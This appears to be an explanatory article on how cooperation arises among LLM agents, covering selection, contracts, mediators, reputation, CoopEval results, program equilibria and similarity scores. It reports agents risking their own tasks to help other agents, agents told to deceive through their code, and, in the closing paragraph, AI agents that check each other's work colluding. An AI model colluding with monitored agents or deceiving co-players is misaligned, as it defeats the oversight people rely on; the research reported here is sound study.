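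*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 GPT-4o agents on various networks and let their written strategies evolve for 100 generations. Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma persisted on every network, but its stability depended heavily on how the network connected the agents.

### Competition between groups

In the simplified collective-risk example, a Qwen agent always earns slightly more than the Gemini agents in its group, but an all-Gemini group earns far more than an all-Qwen group. Copying the best individual in each group would therefore spread Qwen, while copying the best group, as in group selection, would spread Gemini.

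In June 2026, Celiktemel and colleagues, who include Vallinder and Hughes, tested how selection affects cooperation among LLM agents. According to Huynh and colleagues, the agents' prompts collapsed into defection under selection between individuals but stayed prosocial under selection between groups. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites a compatible finding by Tonini and Galke that repeated interaction and competition between groups help to sustain cooperation among language models. But it also cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which pressure to survive made debating agents overly competitive and worse at the task.

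Both kinds of selection could act on commercial agents. A person choosing an assistant will probably compare its results with those of other people's assistants, which favours agents that gain at their neighbours' expense. A company that runs a team of agents can instead compare the team's total with those of other teams, which favours agents that help their teammates. Selection between teams does not protect outsiders, however. For example, a team of sellers could raise its total by keeping prices high.

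Agents have sometimes put a group's aims before their own task outside games too. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the other agents. All the agents were OpenAI's and shared an objective, so the case is not evidence that they would have done the same for another company's agents.

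## Reputation, mediators, contracts and visible similarity

The remedies in earlier sections change the agents themselves, through their rewards, learning rules or prompts. A marketplace operator usually cannot do this, because the agents trading there come from many developers, but it can change the rules under which they interact. Tewolde and colleagues call such a change a cooperation mechanism if it can make it in selfish agents' interest to cooperate, leaves them free to act as before, and adds no payoff from outside.

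### Contracts and mediators

Suppose two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract before they move. If only one of them defects, the defector pays the cooperator 1.5. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Row now earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if the other player defects. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would be enough, because a player would otherwise gain exactly 1 by defecting. Both players have a reason to sign, since each can expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

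Both players have to agree to the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that players do not reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can only commit to payments unilaterally.

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Row's payoffs are then:

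| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if Column delegates too. Mediation involves no payments, so it can work where players have no way to pay each other. But the mediator must defect for a lone delegator. If it cooperated, that player would get 0 against a defector, and delegating would be no safer than cooperating.

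### Reputation

Tit-for-tat relies on direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner the way that partner treated it. In a large marketplace, two agents may never meet again, so cooperation has to rely on indirect reciprocity, in which strangers who have seen an agent's record of defection later defect against it.

A record of moves alone can mislead an agent that is meeting another for the first time. Suppose agent A defects against B, which had always cooperated. C then meets A, sees that A defected, and defects to punish it. When D meets C, the record shows only that C defected, so C looks as bad as A. If D punishes C, the punishment spreads to agents that did nothing wrong. C might foresee this and cooperate with A to protect its own record, and A would then escape punishment.

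A rule known as standing avoids both problems. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against an agent in good standing, so C keeps its standing when it punishes A. To apply the rule, D must know whom C defected against and whether that agent was in good standing, which depends on A's past actions and the standing of A's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a full record of this kind can support cooperation through credible threats. If agents see only their partner's own history, the proof guarantees only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

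### CoopEval

In theory, several mechanisms can support the same cooperative outcome. CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, tests how well language models use these mechanisms in four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When both charge 5, either can earn 6 by charging 4. The same incentive to undercut exists at every price above 2, so both end up charging 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest in a business, which then decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the business shares, both earn 10. If the business keeps everything, it earns 20 and the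 investor gets nothing. An investor who expects this doesn't invest, and both end up with 4.

The six model variants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played every possible match-up three times and made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and did not name the games.

With repetition or reputation, each round led to another with probability 0.8, and agents saw up to three past rounds. The reputation variants gave each agent a new random partner every round. One variant showed the partner's recent rounds, while the other also showed what the partner's former partners had done, and their partners in turn. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design and voted for all the proposals it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and a contract took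 effect only if every agent then signed it.

The table gives the average payoffs, where 0 is the result of universal defection and 1 the result of universal cooperation:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
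| Reputation, partner only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer variants defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money about 80 per cent of the time. The instruction to maximise points probably explains part of why these results differ from those of studies that gave models no goal.

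Contracts lead largely because of the public goods game, where a contract can charge only the free-rider, whereas punishing the free-rider by withholding contributions also hurts the third player.

Mediation and contracts also need only one good design. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, it was an equilibrium for all agents to delegate under 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators. The share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, mostly because of proposals from weaker models. The vote filtered out many of the bad designs and saved the agents from having to coordinate on one of several similar mediators.

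Contracts can also shift points from generous agents to others. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point from universal defection, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from universal cooperation. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, but a mechanism's average can hide a poor result for one participant.

### Why reputation did badly

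In theory, the fuller record should have helped, but agents did worse with it. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that models find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. With a contract, agents are told the new payoffs, and with a mediator, they only have to decide whether to delegate. Under reputation, an agent has to interpret a history and guess how its partner will interpret its own. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players in their reasoning for 58 per cent of reputation decisions, far more often than under any other mechanism.

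The agents' behaviour also suggests that they had no shared way of interpreting the records. When their partner had defected in the previous round, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although an agent then has less reason to protect its reputation.

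These results concern two ways of presenting a record, and Tewolde warns against generalizing from them to all forms of reputation. The agents had no chance to agree on a norm such as standing. In an experiment that Tewolde and colleagues cite, people gave more under indirect than under direct reciprocity, so the weak effect of reputation here may well be specific to the models or the format.

### Selection and the equilibria that remain

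Tewolde and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to the models that earned more. The average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with no mechanism, but rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1.00 with either mediation or contracts. They did not run this simulation for reputation, where an agent's payoff comes from a changing series of partners rather than one match-up.

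Selection favors the agents that earn more. In the unmodified Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so cooperation dies out. Suppose instead that a mediator is available and a share x of agents delegates to it while the rest defect. Delegators earn 2 with each other and 1 with defectors, for an average of 1 + x, while defectors always earn 1. The share of delegators therefore grows, however small it is at the start.

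In CoopEval, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate and earned the least under mediation. As these two models became rarer, the other models met more partners that also delegated, and average payoffs rose.

The effect of repetition depends more on the starting mix of strategies. With a 0.8 chance of another round, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection only if tit-for-tat players make up more than a quarter of the population. Selection raised cooperation when these six models started in equal shares, but it could destroy cooperation in a market that starts with few reciprocators.

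This is consistent with the theorem behind CoopEval, which covers any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Contracts, mediation, repetition and reputation with the full record can each support such an outcome in equilibrium, as long as further rounds are likely enough in the mechanisms that rely on them. In the proof, everyone plays their part in the better outcome and returns to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

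Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. If every other player will reject all contracts and defect, signing one changes nothing, and defecting is still the best response. Delegating to a mediator likewise changes nothing if nobody else delegates. The theorem therefore shows that selfish agents can cooperate under these mechanisms, and the experiments provide the evidence that they do.

### Agents that read each other's code

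Agents can also make credible commitments by showing each other how they will decide. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe two programs that can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. One of them, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 2 each, and any other program earns at most 1 against CliqueBot, so neither player gains by switching. But if two developers wrote the same rule in slightly different code, their programs would defect against each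 other.

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A partner therefore cannot exploit it, and the two programs do not need identical text. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy needs a proof that the other will find a proof.

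This follows from Löb's theorem in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because a proof of it would lead both programs to cooperate.

A program can also simulate the other program to see what it does. Two programs that only did this would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, which ends the chain.

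With the payoffs used here, a constant defector earns 3 against this program with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. Cooperating earns 2, so it is at least as good if ε is at most 1/2. The chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, must therefore be at least 1/2, which is also the threshold for the chance of another round in a repeated game. With three players, each simulation may start two more, and the process may never end.

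These programs can work in theory but are hard to use against arbitrary code. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played at random (Glass, 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Transparency also permits many equilibria, including unequal ones and mutual defection. If two developers submit programs from different equilibria, the programs may fail to cooperate, as can also happen in a repeated game.

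### Language models as readers

Language models may be able to read a co-player's program where formal proofs are impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes this approach. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

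This question is easier than the one an agent faces in practice. There, the agent must predict how a program will treat it, and the program's author may have written the code to mislead readers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 agents write programs for ten rounds, with access to their opponent's previous program. They told some agents to avoid exploiting others, some to deceive, and some only to maximise their payoff.

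When the researchers simulated selection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their own payoff took over. After the first round, the programs used the opponent's code much less, as the agents came to rely on the history of play. All the agents ran on one model, so the results don't show how well models from different developers would read each other's programs.

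Glass used short texts instead of code as strategies. In each game, one player either split a sum with the other or kept it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided which of these the first player's strategy implied. The winner among nine strategies split the sum with every strategy that would split with it, and with no others. The strategy that always split came eighth, and the one that always kept everything came last. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with at least 96 per cent of the decisions.

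When two copies of the winning strategy meet, its text is consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking. The model interpreting the text chose sharing, so part of the cooperation came from that model's tendency to share, and another interpreter might choose differently. Two of the strategies also enforced cooperation by incompatible rules. One took from anyone who shared with defectors, and the other took from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer, so they always took from each other.

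### Cooperation with similar agents

An agent rarely has full access to a co-player's program, but it may know roughly how similar the co-player is to itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of the difference between their policies. Each agent cooperates if the number does not exceed its threshold.

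Suppose the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9, it cooperates 80 per cent of the time, but the gap also reduces its partner's cooperation to 90 per cent. With the payoffs used here, the agent gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.2 from its partner's, so it breaks even. If each act of cooperation gave the partner 3 instead of 2, the agent would lose 0.3 from its partner's defections and end up worse off.

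Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable measure of the difference between agents can support every outcome that full transparency can. For some symmetric games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also gave conditions under which the best equilibrium is unique and treats both players equally, which would spare developers a bargaining problem. Cooperation was harder to learn, and agents that started from random policies generally ended in mutual defection. Agents partially cooperated only after the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

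Here similarity works as an incentive, since a developer who makes an agent less cooperative also makes it look less similar. When a language model receives a fixed similarity score, its choice no longer affects the score, but it can still treat that choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Evidential decision theory allows this reasoning, while causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice, so it recommends defection at any score.

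Let b be the probability that an agent's co-player would switch from defection to cooperation if the agent did. An agent that reasons evidentially expects to earn 2b by cooperating and 1 by continuing to defect, so cooperating is better when b exceeds one half.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models with similarity scores from 0 to 100 per cent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, taking ten samples for each decision. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, always defected at 0 per cent and switched to full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 per cent, but was zero when the score was 100 per cent. The models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to raise their own payoff. Similarity supported much less cooperation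 when there were more than two players.

The models were poor at judging whether a score was informative. When the prompt stated that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude responded much as they did to other scores. DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised the scores as noise, but when the score was 100 per cent they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. Models that read each other's answers and reasoning also tended to overrate their similarity, judging themselves highly alike even on a hard exam where their answers often differed.

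Similarity scores based on agreement in moral or personality tests led to payoffs of 0.71 to 0.73 on CoopEval's scale, while scores based on the exam led to only 0.02. When models judged similarity themselves, payoffs ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The researchers rank the moral and personality scores just above mediation, but this compares results from the Prisoner's Dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, repetition, mediation and contracts all did better, although the models tested differed.

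### Enforcement, honest records and verifiable code

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers' software collected the payments, kept the records and ran the programs as written. Outside the laboratory, someone has to provide these services, and the agents' owners may have reason to cheat.

Contracts have the firmest basis in existing institutions. The companies and people behind the agents can sign ordinary contracts, and a platform that holds deposits can collect small payments without going to court. But the enforcer has to see what each agent did. A platform can easily check whether a seller delivered the goods, but not whether a negotiating agent lied about how much its owner valued them.

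Online marketplaces already track reputation through ratings and transaction histories. These usually record how a seller behaved but not the other party's standing, which the standing rule requires. A seller with a bad record may be able to open a new account or improve the record with false reviews. With AI agents, an owner can also replace the model behind an account. Even models from the same developer can differ greatly in how much they cooperate, so a good record earned with one model can be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

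Tewolde compares mediation to drivers following a navigation app's routes. The app can coordinate its users but does not act against drivers who choose their own route, so it lacks the threat that makes delegation worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A trading platform could run a mediator that has this threat if the agents trusted it to follow its published plan.

Verifiable code is the least available. Duclaux and colleagues point out that agents can often query a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company or model family it comes from. Published weights would not be enough to verify an agent's behaviour, because the owner's prompt also shapes it and the agent might not be running those weights. Owners could instead submit written strategies for a platform to publish and run, but the other agents would then have to trust the platform.

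Similarity is easier to establish, since many agents run on the same few models, but it is also easy to fake. The models' response to random scores suggests that a co-player could get some of them to cooperate by inventing a similarity score, and then defect.

Even a mechanism with honest records and reliable enforcement can harm people outside the game, as happens when pricing algorithms collude. CoopEval counts two sellers in the traveller's dilemma as fully cooperating when both charge the highest price. Duclaux and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. In their simulations, agents that knew more about each other cooperated more, so an operator who relies on such checks may want to limit what the agents learn about each other.
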